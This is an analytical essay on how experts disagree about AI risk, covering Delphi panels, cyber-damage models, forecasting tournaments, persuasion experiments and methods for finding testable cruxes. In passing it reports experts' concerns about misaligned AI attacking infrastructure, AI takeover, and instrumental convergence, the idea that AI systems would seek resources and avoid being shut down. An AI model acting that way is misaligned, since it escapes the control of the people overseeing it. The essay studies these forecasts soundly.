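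Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% (50% in their supplement) matched it exactly. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, but only 14% of those with a median of 3. If the researchers applied both conditions throughout, part of this gap comes from the rule itself. When the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half of the experts must have answered exactly 5, which nearly meets the second condition. A median of 3 doesn't require that many experts to answer exactly 3.

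It is unclear how much of this agreement the Delphi process produced. Dalkey's experiments suggest that judging a Delphi result requires comparing the first-round answers with the last, but the paper and its supplement do not report how much ratings changed between rounds or for which risks the spread narrowed. The charts on MIT's *Delphi findings* page compare risks and scenarios, not rounds. The researchers have made their data public, so others may be able to calculate the changes.

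The design may have discouraged experts from making large changes to their answers. In later rounds, the survey already contained their previous answers, and in the experiment by Meijering and Tobi, people who saw their earlier answers were less likely to change them. The experts may also have had only one chance to revise their severity estimates after seeing other people's. The supplement shows feedback on vulnerability from rounds 2 and 3, but feedback on severity only from round 3.

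In the published comments, some experts changed their ratings for reasons that others could examine. One had rated education as minimally vulnerable to the risks of many AI systems interacting, but changed this to highly vulnerable after reading other people's comments. The expert's reason was that students, teachers and administrators now all use AI tools, while schools vary widely in their ability to oversee them. Another expert, who had rated every actor as highly vulnerable to false information because none could check facts on a large scale, kept that rating: "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating." The researchers chose the excerpts partly for clarity, so we can't tell from them whether experts more often changed their ratings or kept them.

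### What the panel still disagreed about

Saeri and colleagues regard the remaining disagreement about vulnerability as largely factual, because better evidence could show who is exposed to which risks. They regard the disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, because more data would not settle whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for what its customers' AI systems do. The experts tended to expect "substantial" harm and disagreed mainly about the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization. The researchers suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on questions that could distinguish between their views, may resolve disagreements that Delphi could not.

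This way of sorting the disagreements is useful, but it doesn't fit all of the experts' comments. Some disputes about vulnerability were about what the word means. One expert objected to the panel's view that users are highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems, arguing that users suffer the consequences but developers and the companies deploying AI are the ones exposed to the attacks. A clearer definition of vulnerability would settle that dispute, but better evidence about attacks wouldn't.

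Disputes about responsibility were partly factual. The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for a single rating covering all three. Only obligation is clearly a matter of values. One expert thought the panel had misjudged what developers of general-purpose AI can technically do to keep misinformation from spreading, which someone could investigate. Another compared AI developers to knife makers, who would sell only blunt knives if society held them more responsible for knife crime than it held the criminals. That is mostly an argument about who should be blamed. If the researchers had asked for three separate ratings, they could have seen how much of the disagreement was about facts and how much was about values.

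The disagreements about severity look like the best place to search for cruxes. On misalignment, one expert predicted that by 2030 AI systems would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and that misaligned systems could use this ability to attack critical infrastructure. Another expected many narrow systems to cause smaller kinds of damage. Events before 2030 could make either view much less plausible. The comments on AI welfare, the risk that people mistreat AI systems able to suffer, are less promising. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that this risk amounts to nothing, but thought that if such systems did exist, their suffering could far exceed that of all factory farming. It is hard to think of an event that would change this person's mind by 2030.

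### Estimating the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks

A panel can also estimate the separate parts of a calculation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, each representing a different type of cyberattack. Every model multiplies four factors to get the expected damage in a year:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

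Suppose 100 groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, attempts per group to 15, the success rate to 8% and the cost per success to $250,000, the expected damage rises to $36 million. The total more than triples even though no single factor grows by more than 60%.

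The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that performed at a given level on Cybench or BountyBench, two benchmarks that test AI systems on cybersecurity tasks. They gave a range as well as a best guess, and a computer repeatedly drew values from these ranges to produce a distribution for the total damage. After that, the researchers can use a new AI system's benchmark score to update the estimate without convening another panel.

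Nine cybersecurity experts used the IDEA protocol to make these estimates for one of the nine models. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, which can't go above 100%. These differences multiply, so if one expert's figures for all three quantities are three times another's, their estimates of the total damage will differ by a factor of 27 even if they agree about the chance of success. The experts also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so they were furthest apart about the most capable systems, which people deciding on future safeguards most need to understand.

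Panels like this need a lot of expert time, and the researchers note that critics often fault quantitative risk assessment for being hard to scale up. They tried using language models as simulated experts and had a human expert check for implausible values. The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the human ones, but for quantities they often predicted a significantly smaller effect from AI, and they gave narrower ranges, especially for more capable systems. Nobody knows the true values, so it is impossible to say which group was more accurate. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) also applies language models to structured risk estimation.

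In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage. The predicted damage was significantly higher for systems that could reliably complete every task in the benchmarks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right given that a human panel worked on only one model. Their stronger argument for publishing them is that experts can then "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". For example, if two experts agree about success rates but differ tenfold on how many new attackers AI will create, they know to look for evidence about the number of new attackers.

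### From a ranking of risks to a choice of questions

A ranking of risks is a sensible place to start when choosing questions because it can keep a small group from studying only the risks its members already care about. People who worry mainly about misalignment might otherwise pay little attention to power centralization, which the 272 experts judged about as likely to cause a catastrophe. The experts' comments are probably more useful than the ranking, since they contain specific predictions that someone could turn into questions.

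The Delphi study contains no conditional forecasts about particular events. The experts said how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe, but not what would make them raise or lower that estimate. Their estimates under the two scenarios come closest, since each assumes the world takes a certain path. But nobody could say for certain in 2030 whether governments and companies had made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The researchers kept the description short to avoid steering the experts, and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies.

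The cyber models do better on this point. Murray and colleagues want to make it possible to claim, for example, that if an AI system scores above a certain level on a benchmark, experts can be 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. Anyone can check whether a system has reached that score. To work out how much they expect to learn from the result, the experts would also have to estimate how likely that score is.

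The Delphi study also offers little guidance on what anyone should do. Slattery told MIT Sloan that one of its main aims was "to figure out who needs to do what differently". The experts' ratings help identify the "who", but the researchers didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. That may be a reason to do more, but it doesn't help a government choose between, say, compulsory insurance and limits on what developers may release.

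A lower-ranked risk may be a better one to ask about than the highest-ranked. Suppose every expert puts the risk from power centralization at 20% and expects to learn little more about it by 2030. Suppose also that half of them put the risk from weapons at 1% and the other half at 11%, because they disagree about whether next year's AI systems will be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Power centralization ranks higher, but testing next year's systems would do more to settle the experts' disagreement.

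## Whether argument alone changes estimates of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute organized two long debates, in 2022 and 2023, between people with high and low estimates of AI risk, and neither brought the sides much closer. Had argument persuaded them, they would not have needed to wait for tests of future AI systems. Argument may work better on people who are new to the subject, but the main evidence for this comes from a single evening at Harvard.

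### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to a post that Hadshar wrote with the institute, its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some of the experts studied dangers other than AI. Participants went through four stages, forecasting alone at first and later working in teams. The organizers rewarded persuasive written reasons as well as accuracy. For long-range questions, they also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for correctly predicting other forecasters' answers. Participants could therefore gain by understanding the other side even if they disagreed with it.

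In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster at 2.13%. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so arguing about near-term progress would probably not have closed the gap.

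Rosenberg and colleagues quote three readers who thought the debate had been too shallow to test anything. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey had also mostly forgotten that smart people still thought recent AI progress was hype, and so had no case ready for them. Damien Laird, another participant, saw team members post fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on.

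### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and much more contact between them. It recruited eleven skeptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organizers expected them to put the risk above 10%. To find them, the organizers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study.

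Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Each person summarized the other's view, and then the pair looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the project's online forum when discussions became combative. The skeptics were also asked to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. The concerned group had no extra reading or sessions, so the project put more effort into persuading the skeptics. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

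By the end, the skeptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median had fallen from 25% to 20%. The concerned median was still about 170 times the skeptic median, down from 250 times at the start. It isn't clear that the skeptics became more worried as a group, because their mean estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typo.

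Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the reasons they gave do not point to persuasion. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and regulators and the public were beginning to respond. Three of the six cited policy responses, including one who went from 60% to 30% partly because of a "shift in public consciousness". A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of one, and the sixth gave no reason.

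The 2023 study had no comparison group that spent eight weeks forecasting without talking to the other side. Dalkey found that people can converge simply by answering twice, so even the small changes in the study may have had little to do with the debate.

Opponents in other fields report more change in their beliefs, though they often have new data. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether working with an opponent had changed either side's beliefs. About 34% described a change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated". One scholar in this last group said that the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. The participants in the AI study had only each other's arguments, most of which people had been making for years, and no experiment to run together.

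### Whether the two sides understood each other

Eight weeks of discussion is a poor test of whether argument works if the participants misunderstand each other's arguments. To check for this, Rosenberg and colleagues surveyed everyone at the end of the project, asking them to name the three best arguments on each side. They then compared each group's own arguments with the other group's account of them.

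The lists mostly matched. The skeptics had argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing every human is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The concerned participants listed all three. As reasons for concern, both groups named the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of making AI pursue human aims, and the commercial pressure on AI companies to be careless. Both also named instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being shut down would be useful to AI systems with very different goals.

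The skeptics' account of the concerned position left out a possibly important claim from the concerned group's own list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right, some of them unlikely. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The skeptics instead gave an argument for caution, that people should prepare for the worst when they don't know what AI will be able to do. Someone can accept that argument as a reason to act on a small risk without raising their estimate of the risk.

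Seven skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied, while six concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied. Some participants said the other side had misunderstood their arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one part of their report and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, since asking outsiders to tell a group's own arguments from its opponents' version of them would have been a harder test.

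### Closer over a thousand years

The two groups came much closer on a different question. This was the question about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which the researchers added at a participant's suggestion and which produced medians of 40% and 30%. The groups expected the trouble at very different times:

| When the first bad outcome happens | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
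|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

The researchers changed the outcomes and the time horizon at once, and the two changes had different effects. Including milder outcomes brought the groups' medians closer in ratio but further apart in percentage points. Before 2100, the concerned median is about five times the skeptic median for the wider set of outcomes, a gap of 27 points, compared with about 170 times and 20 points for existential catastrophe. Extending the horizon to a thousand years narrows the gap for the wider set to 10 points.

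The skeptics gave later dates than the concerned group, but both groups thought AI would probably become powerful this century. The skeptics' median chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% for the concerned group. The skeptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society would adopt the technology slowly. They also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

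This agreement is a useful finding about what the two sides believe, but argument may not have produced it. The researchers didn't ask the same questions at the start, so the groups may have already agreed about the distant future. Forecasts for 3023 are also even harder to trust than forecasts for 2100.

### A short reading and a public talk

Everyone in the 2023 study had already thought about AI risk. Two other studies presented arguments to people, many of whom had thought about it less.

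*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", then read a randomly assigned passage and rated the statements again. Three of the four passages warned about advanced technology and came from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose *Situational Awareness* describes a dramatic near future. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, served as a baseline because it didn't mention human-level AI or existential risk.

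Concern rose slightly after the readings, but too little to rule out chance, and the four passages had similar effects. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage, and the reading took less than five minutes. Field also measured agreement with statements, so someone could have doubled their estimate of the risk without changing any answer.

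The Harvard study found a clearer change. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned Soares and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

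The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. The increases were concentrated among people who knew less about the subject:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
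| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These results mostly fit a simple account in which an argument changes people's minds the first time they hear it and does little after that. But this account doesn't explain why people less familiar with the subject ended up with higher estimates than the more familiar ones. Before the event, people's estimates had no significant relationship to how much they knew about the subject, so if the talk had only taught newcomers what the others already knew, their estimates should have stayed similar. The less familiar people may have been persuaded by a case whose weaknesses the others already knew, or they may have been responding partly to the speaker and the occasion.

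Kestin and Soares take the accompanying rise in confidence as a sign that the attendees had updated their beliefs. It is weak evidence that the new beliefs were better, because a good speaker can make an audience more confident of something false. The attendees also chose to come to a talk with an alarming title, and they answered the second survey right after hearing from one of the people who wrote up the study. Nobody has reported whether the change lasted a month.

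The Harvard result is compatible with Field's because the audiences and formats differed. Field's respondents were AI professionals who read alone for a few minutes, and many had never heard the terms that AI safety researchers use. The Harvard audience spent an hour with a speaker they had chosen to hear. A fair comparison would give the same argument, in the same form, to newcomers from both groups: AI professionals and people who choose to attend such a talk.

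### Starting points and long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the disagreement comes from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. The skeptics reasoned from humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years and the usually slow pace of change in the world, while the concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

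One concerned participant, whom the researchers call Teshi, described the resulting styles of reasoning as "default-success" and "default-failure". Suppose a skeptic thinks five things must all go wrong for humanity to die out, and gives each a 30% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying the five chances gives a risk of 0.24%. Suppose a concerned person thinks five things must all go right for humanity to survive, and gives each an 80% chance. Humanity then has a 33% chance of surviving, so the risk is 67%, even though this person is quite optimistic about every step.

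This helps explain why a good argument may barely change an estimate. If someone persuades the skeptic that one of the five steps has a 60% chance, which is a large concession, the estimate rises only from 0.24% to 0.49%. To change it substantially, an opponent would have to show that the list itself is wrong, for example because one failure would make all the others nearly certain.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, leads to a similar conclusion. To move from 0.1% to 20%, a skeptic would need evidence that is about 250 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Evidence ten times as likely would move them only to 1%. An argument they have already heard and discounted provides almost no new evidence. On this view, the skeptics could have listened carefully, reasoned well, and still ended the project at 0.12%.

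Many skeptics also distrusted the kind of argument they were hearing. One had discussed enough thought experiments at college to treat them with "a high degree of skepticism". Some of Field's respondents reacted the same way to their readings, and one complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about whether this is a difference in worldview. One replied that nobody can call it one without knowing whether the concerned group also trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves. A skeptic can point to history, because nobody has ever built an AI that could kill everyone, but anyone predicting a break with history needs several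 steps to explain why it will happen.

A third reader accepted this but thought it left the concerned group with a problem. Long arguments about the future are usually wrong, this reader wrote, so one that fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough. The point has some force, but it assumes the superforecasters were neutral judges of the argument. The superforecasters' case did just as little to persuade the tournament's AI experts, and the Forecasting Research Institute later found the two groups about equally accurate on its short-range questions.

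"Worldview" is also a vague explanation for a disagreement, and it can make the disagreement sound more hopeless than it is. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, is more precise, breaking arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. Doing the same for the 2023 study would separate a dispute about whether one AI failure makes the next more likely, which evidence could help settle, from a general preference for theory.

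### Loyalty, unfamiliarity and selection

The participants may also have been loyal to their own side. Each group would learn more if its own experts changed their minds than if the other side's did. The reader who doubted long arguments also suspected the concerned group of bias, because its members would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas superforecasters lose little by admitting to a 2% risk. But superforecasters have something to lose too, because their reputation depends on not being carried away by dramatic predictions.

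Rosenberg and colleagues think trust is a better explanation than conformity. If people whose reasoning you respect become less worried, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. The study can't separate the two motives. But loyalty alone would not explain why most participants summarized their opponents fairly, or why more than half of one group moved toward the other side's estimate.

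Field suggests that much skepticism comes from not knowing the research. Only 21% of the experts said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to think people overstate catastrophic risks. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Concern may also lead to familiarity, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Unfamiliarity is an especially poor explanation for the views of the 2023 skeptics, who spent a median of 80 hours on the project and could explain instrumental convergence themselves.

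The way the institute chose its participants probably matters more. It recruited the skeptics from people whose estimates were still below 1% in a four-month tournament full of arguments about AI risk. Such arguments had already failed to move them much, and eight more weeks were unlikely to change that. Selection cannot explain everything, because the two sides in the tournament did not persuade each other either, and the tournament had not chosen people for their extreme views. Still, the 2023 result is weak evidence about people with estimates in the middle. A study could recruit researchers who put the risk at around 3%, randomly assign half of them to eight weeks of debate, and ask all of them for a new estimate six months later.

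## Turning a disagreement into questions that can be answered

The 2023 debate changed few minds, but its participants also had to find questions that might change their minds later. Other groups have looked for such questions by having two people talk, interviewing one expert, or running language models over recorded arguments. With any of these methods, someone then has to word each question so that people who disagree about AI can agree on its answer in 2030, and several promising ideas lost most of their value at this step.

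### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques in workshops, developed double crux, a method for two people who disagree. Duncan Sabien described it in a 2017 essay. Each person looks for a claim that their own opinion depends on. They then compare these claims and look for one that both opinions depend on, so that one person would switch sides if it were true and the other if it were false. If they find one, they can investigate that claim instead of arguing about the original dispute.

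Suppose Dana thinks a company should keep its new AI model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) secret, and Omar thinks the company should publish them. Dana expects criminals to remove the model's safeguards cheaply, and Omar expects that to cost more than most criminals could afford. They agree to have a security team try to remove the safeguards with $10,000. Dana will accept publication if the team fails, and Omar will oppose publication if it succeeds. Before the test starts, Dana should imagine the team failing. If she would still object to publication, the safeguards were not her real reason, and the two of them need to look for another question to test.

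This works best when an opinion depends on one claim. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 20% may have six separate reasons, and giving up any one of them might lower the estimate only to 17%. Answering a question that matters to both people can also widen their disagreement, as the question about economic growth would for Stella and Vincent.

The 2023 study provides some indirect evidence on whether double crux works. The participants' fortnightly calls were close to double crux and produced questions that mattered to both sides. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that one of the best questions resolving by 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. This is a reason not to expect double crux to settle the dispute about AI. It is weaker evidence about ordinary disagreements, because the organizers chose people with extreme differences and had no comparison group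 of pairs who simply talked. A direct test would randomly assign pairs to double crux or normal conversation and compare their opinions a month later.

### The conditional-tree interview

From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a method that needs only one expert at a time. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. The ultimate question was whether AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 by 2100.

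A conditional tree is a chain of possible events, with the estimate a person would hold after each one. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of catching a disease. If you learn that they are vaccinated, you might halve your estimate to 5%. If you then learn that they have been exposed, you might multiply it by 3.5, to 17.5%. The interviewees built similar chains for AI, in about an hour:

1. The interviewer explained the method and offered $1,000 if the interview led to one of the project's most valuable questions.
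2. The interviewee estimated the chance of extinction and named the main forces that would raise or lower it.
3. The interviewee spent five to ten minutes listing events that could happen by an early date, such as 2030. Each had to be at least 10% likely and had to raise the estimate a lot.
4. The interviewee picked the best event, or joined several with "and" or "or", and gave the estimate they would hold if it happened.
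5. They repeated the last two steps for two later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, following a path on which the signs of danger grew stronger.

If someone's estimate was already very high, the interviewer asked for events that would lower it instead.

The 10% rule is meant to exclude improbable red flags. The series of dates made people consider what they should observe along the way as well as the final outcome. Several experts said this had prompted them to think differently.

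The choice of interviewees limits what the questions can cover. The institute found its experts through its funder and its own contacts. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The organizers added the three superforecasters to get some less worried views, but most of the questions still came from people who were worried about AI. The questions could easily have left out an event that would strongly reassure a concerned person, or one that only a skeptic would find alarming.

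The interviews led to 75 questions, too many for anyone to consider carefully. To narrow them down, eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and five of the institute's staff and collaborators, standing in for the concerned experts, ranked their favorites. The organizers used these results to choose most of the 13 questions for a longer survey, in which superforecasters were to spend about 20 minutes per question. The screening seems to have worked poorly. When real experts took the longer survey, they did not find the stand-ins' choices more informative than the other questions, so the organizers may have discarded some of the best ones. Even so, the selected questions generally did better than popular questions on forecasting websites.

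A question considered alone can also look more useful than it is, because its answer may give the same information as the answer to another. To check for this overlap, the organizers asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of yes and no answers to four high-scoring questions. Few studies could do this for more questions, since ten would produce 1,024 combinations.

### From 250 ideas to four questions

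In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes during the calls and in forum threads on topics such as robotics and policy. They also considered ideas from the conditional-tree interviews. Every two weeks, the organizers picked about 11 promising ideas, quickly turned them into questions, and asked everyone for ten-minute forecasts. After three rounds, they had forecasts on 33 questions.

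They rewrote only the four most promising of these with more detailed rules and asked participants to spend about an hour on each. The four questions concerned AI regulation, dangerous abilities found by METR or a similar testing group, two AI disasters of increasing size, and very fast economic growth.

This uses people's time efficiently, but the organizers relied on their own judgment to make the first cut. More than 200 of the ideas received no forecasts, so nobody knows whether a better question was among them.

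The ten-minute forecasts were also a rough guide to what people would say after an hour. Participants answered the METR question in both formats, worded slightly differently. In the short version, the median concerned participant put the chance of a yes at 40%, and the median skeptic would have raised their risk estimate to 0.25% if the answer were yes. In the longer version, these figures were 25% and 1%.

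The difference was larger for the question about escalating disasters. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median risk estimate was 37% if the disasters happened and 23% if they didn't. In the hour-long version, the estimates were 17% and 23%. The disasters had become a sign of lower risk instead of higher risk, perhaps because people with more time thought about how governments would react. The wording may also have changed, so the extra time may not explain all of the difference. Still, it is risky to discard a question based on a quick forecast, since the forecast can get the direction wrong.

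### Finding cruxes with language models

Interviewing experts and having them debate takes a lot of their time, and many of their arguments are already on record. The September 2026 version of *Why They Disagree* uses language models to extract the reasoning from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. Two models separately list each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third combines the two lists. The models label each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value. They also fill in premises that the guest relied on but never stated. About three-quarters of the conclusions needed at least one such premise.

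The models then compare optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and look for premises that cannot both be true. One comparison is between the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can keep a superintelligent AI under control forever. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether helpful AI systems could make a serious failure recoverable, and whether past success in countering new technologies is any evidence about dangers that allow no second chance. The models found four more conflicts, but these would disappear if the two men agreed about how gradually AI will improve.

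In the debate about existential risk, causal claims and forecasts made up 39% of the premises but 66% of such basic conflicts. Current facts also made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the conflicts, and values accounted for only 11% of the conflicts. This helps anyone looking for questions that can be answered, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. However, a conflict between premises is not necessarily a crux. Nobody asked LeCun or Yampolskiy how much their estimates would change if they were wrong about gradual improvement, and either might have other reasons for the same conclusion. The method can suggest what to ask people, but identifying a crux still requires their answers.

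Language models can also propose cruxes directly. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models recent news and 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. For each question, a model had to propose one crux that would resolve within a particular 30-day window. Each crux was scored by how much the market price changed, in bits, between the 24 hours before it resolved and the 24 hours after. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds.

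The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Picking a random moment in the window would have scored 0.007, and picking in hindsight the moment of greatest change would have scored 0.129. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. Scores rose steeply with general ability (correlation 0.90), so newer models will probably do better. Even for the weakest models, at least 86% of the cruxes they wrote could be resolved, which suggests that checkable questions are much easier to write than informative ones.

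The same test would be hard to run for AI risk. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will be extinct by 2100, so a market price would be a poor measure of what people believe.

In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know what their own forecasts depend on. They had a model forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times. They defined a crux as a factual question that the forecasts answered differently and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. They asked the model to predict these cruxes, then found the actual ones by comparing finished forecasts in pairs. When they grouped cruxes that meant the same thing, only 13% of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes, compared with the 39% that randomly shuffling cruxes between the two lists would have produced.

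The models in this study were mostly small, and their failure doesn't show that people would fail too. But double crux and conditional-tree interviews both depend on people knowing what would change their minds. A cautious organizer could also ask people for complete arguments and then look for where those arguments differ.

### From a concern to a resolvable question

Operationalizing a vague concern means rewriting it as a question with a date and rules for deciding the answer. This involves a trade-off between staying faithful to the concern and making the answer clear. "Will AI be dangerous by 2030?" is close to what people worry about, but they might never agree on the answer. "Will an AI system score 90% on this test by 2030?" will have a clear answer, but it may have little to do with the danger.

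In the conditional-tree project, experts described their concerns in ordinary language, and a separate team wrote the questions. McCaslin and colleagues explain that the writers considered several versions of each question, comparing how much of the concern each captured, how easy it would be to resolve, and how much effort forecasters would need to answer it. The writers also tried to imagine false positives, where the question resolves yes but what the expert feared has not happened, and false negatives, where it has happened but the question resolves no.

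One expert was worried about "countries incorporating AI decision-making into their nuclear launch process" by 2030. Governments keep these systems secret, so the writers had to rely on things outsiders could see. Under their final wording, the question resolves yes if any one of the following happens by 2030:

- An official of a nuclear power says that it has put AI into its nuclear control system or launch protocol, or plans to.
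- A nuclear power has a malfunction in its control system or launches a weapon, and a current or former official blames an AI system that the government built or commissioned.
- AI becomes a main worry of mainstream nuclear-risk experts, for example by coming up in half of their relevant speeches or newsletters, and a credible report puts US government spending on AI at 0.1% of GDP or more.

The third condition could easily produce a false positive. The US government might spend $30 billion a year on AI for hospitals, tax collection and drones while nuclear experts give speeches against using AI in nuclear weapons systems. The question would resolve yes even if no country had given AI a role in launch decisions, possibly because the speeches had persuaded governments not to.

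A false negative is just as easy to imagine. A government might secretly let an AI system recommend launches. If there were no accident, no official admitted it, and experts were paying little attention to AI, the question would resolve no even though what the expert feared had happened.

Fixing one error tends to make the other worse. If the writers dropped the third condition, they would remove the false positive but miss some secret programs that had alarmed the experts. If they accepted anonymous leaks as evidence, they would catch more secret programs but also more false rumors.

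Such errors make an answer less informative. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that some country will let AI into its nuclear launch process by 2030. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if that happens and 5% if it doesn't, so her overall estimate is 8%. If the question were perfect, its answer would move her estimate to either 20% or 5%. But suppose the question misses half of the real cases and also resolves yes in one-eighth of the futures where no country has done it. Out of 100 futures, 20 now resolve yes, and ten of those are real cases. She should therefore raise her estimate to 12.5% after a yes and lower it to about 6.9% after a no. The gap between the two estimates has shrunk from 15 points to less than 6, although she is just as worried about AI and nuclear weapons.

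Question writers sometimes change a concern on purpose. The conditional-tree team adjusted thresholds or dropped conditions when an answer seemed almost certain, because people would learn little from it. They may have had this in mind when they rewrote one expert's idea of AI systems buying more than $1 million of goods and services a year on their own. The final question could resolve yes, among other ways, if products that make complex purchases on their own earned $10 billion.

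Another expert imagined AI locking large numbers of people out of some important part of life, followed by an inadequate response. The final question covers frozen bank accounts, blocked votes, travel bans and similar restrictions, but not the response. This makes it simpler and more likely to resolve yes, but a yes would no longer show that the response was inadequate. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project doubted that such a warning would necessarily mean higher risk. It might show that AI is more dangerous than people thought, or it might frighten governments into acting in time. Anyone forecasting the risk after a yes must guess how governments will respond, and two people may guess differently.

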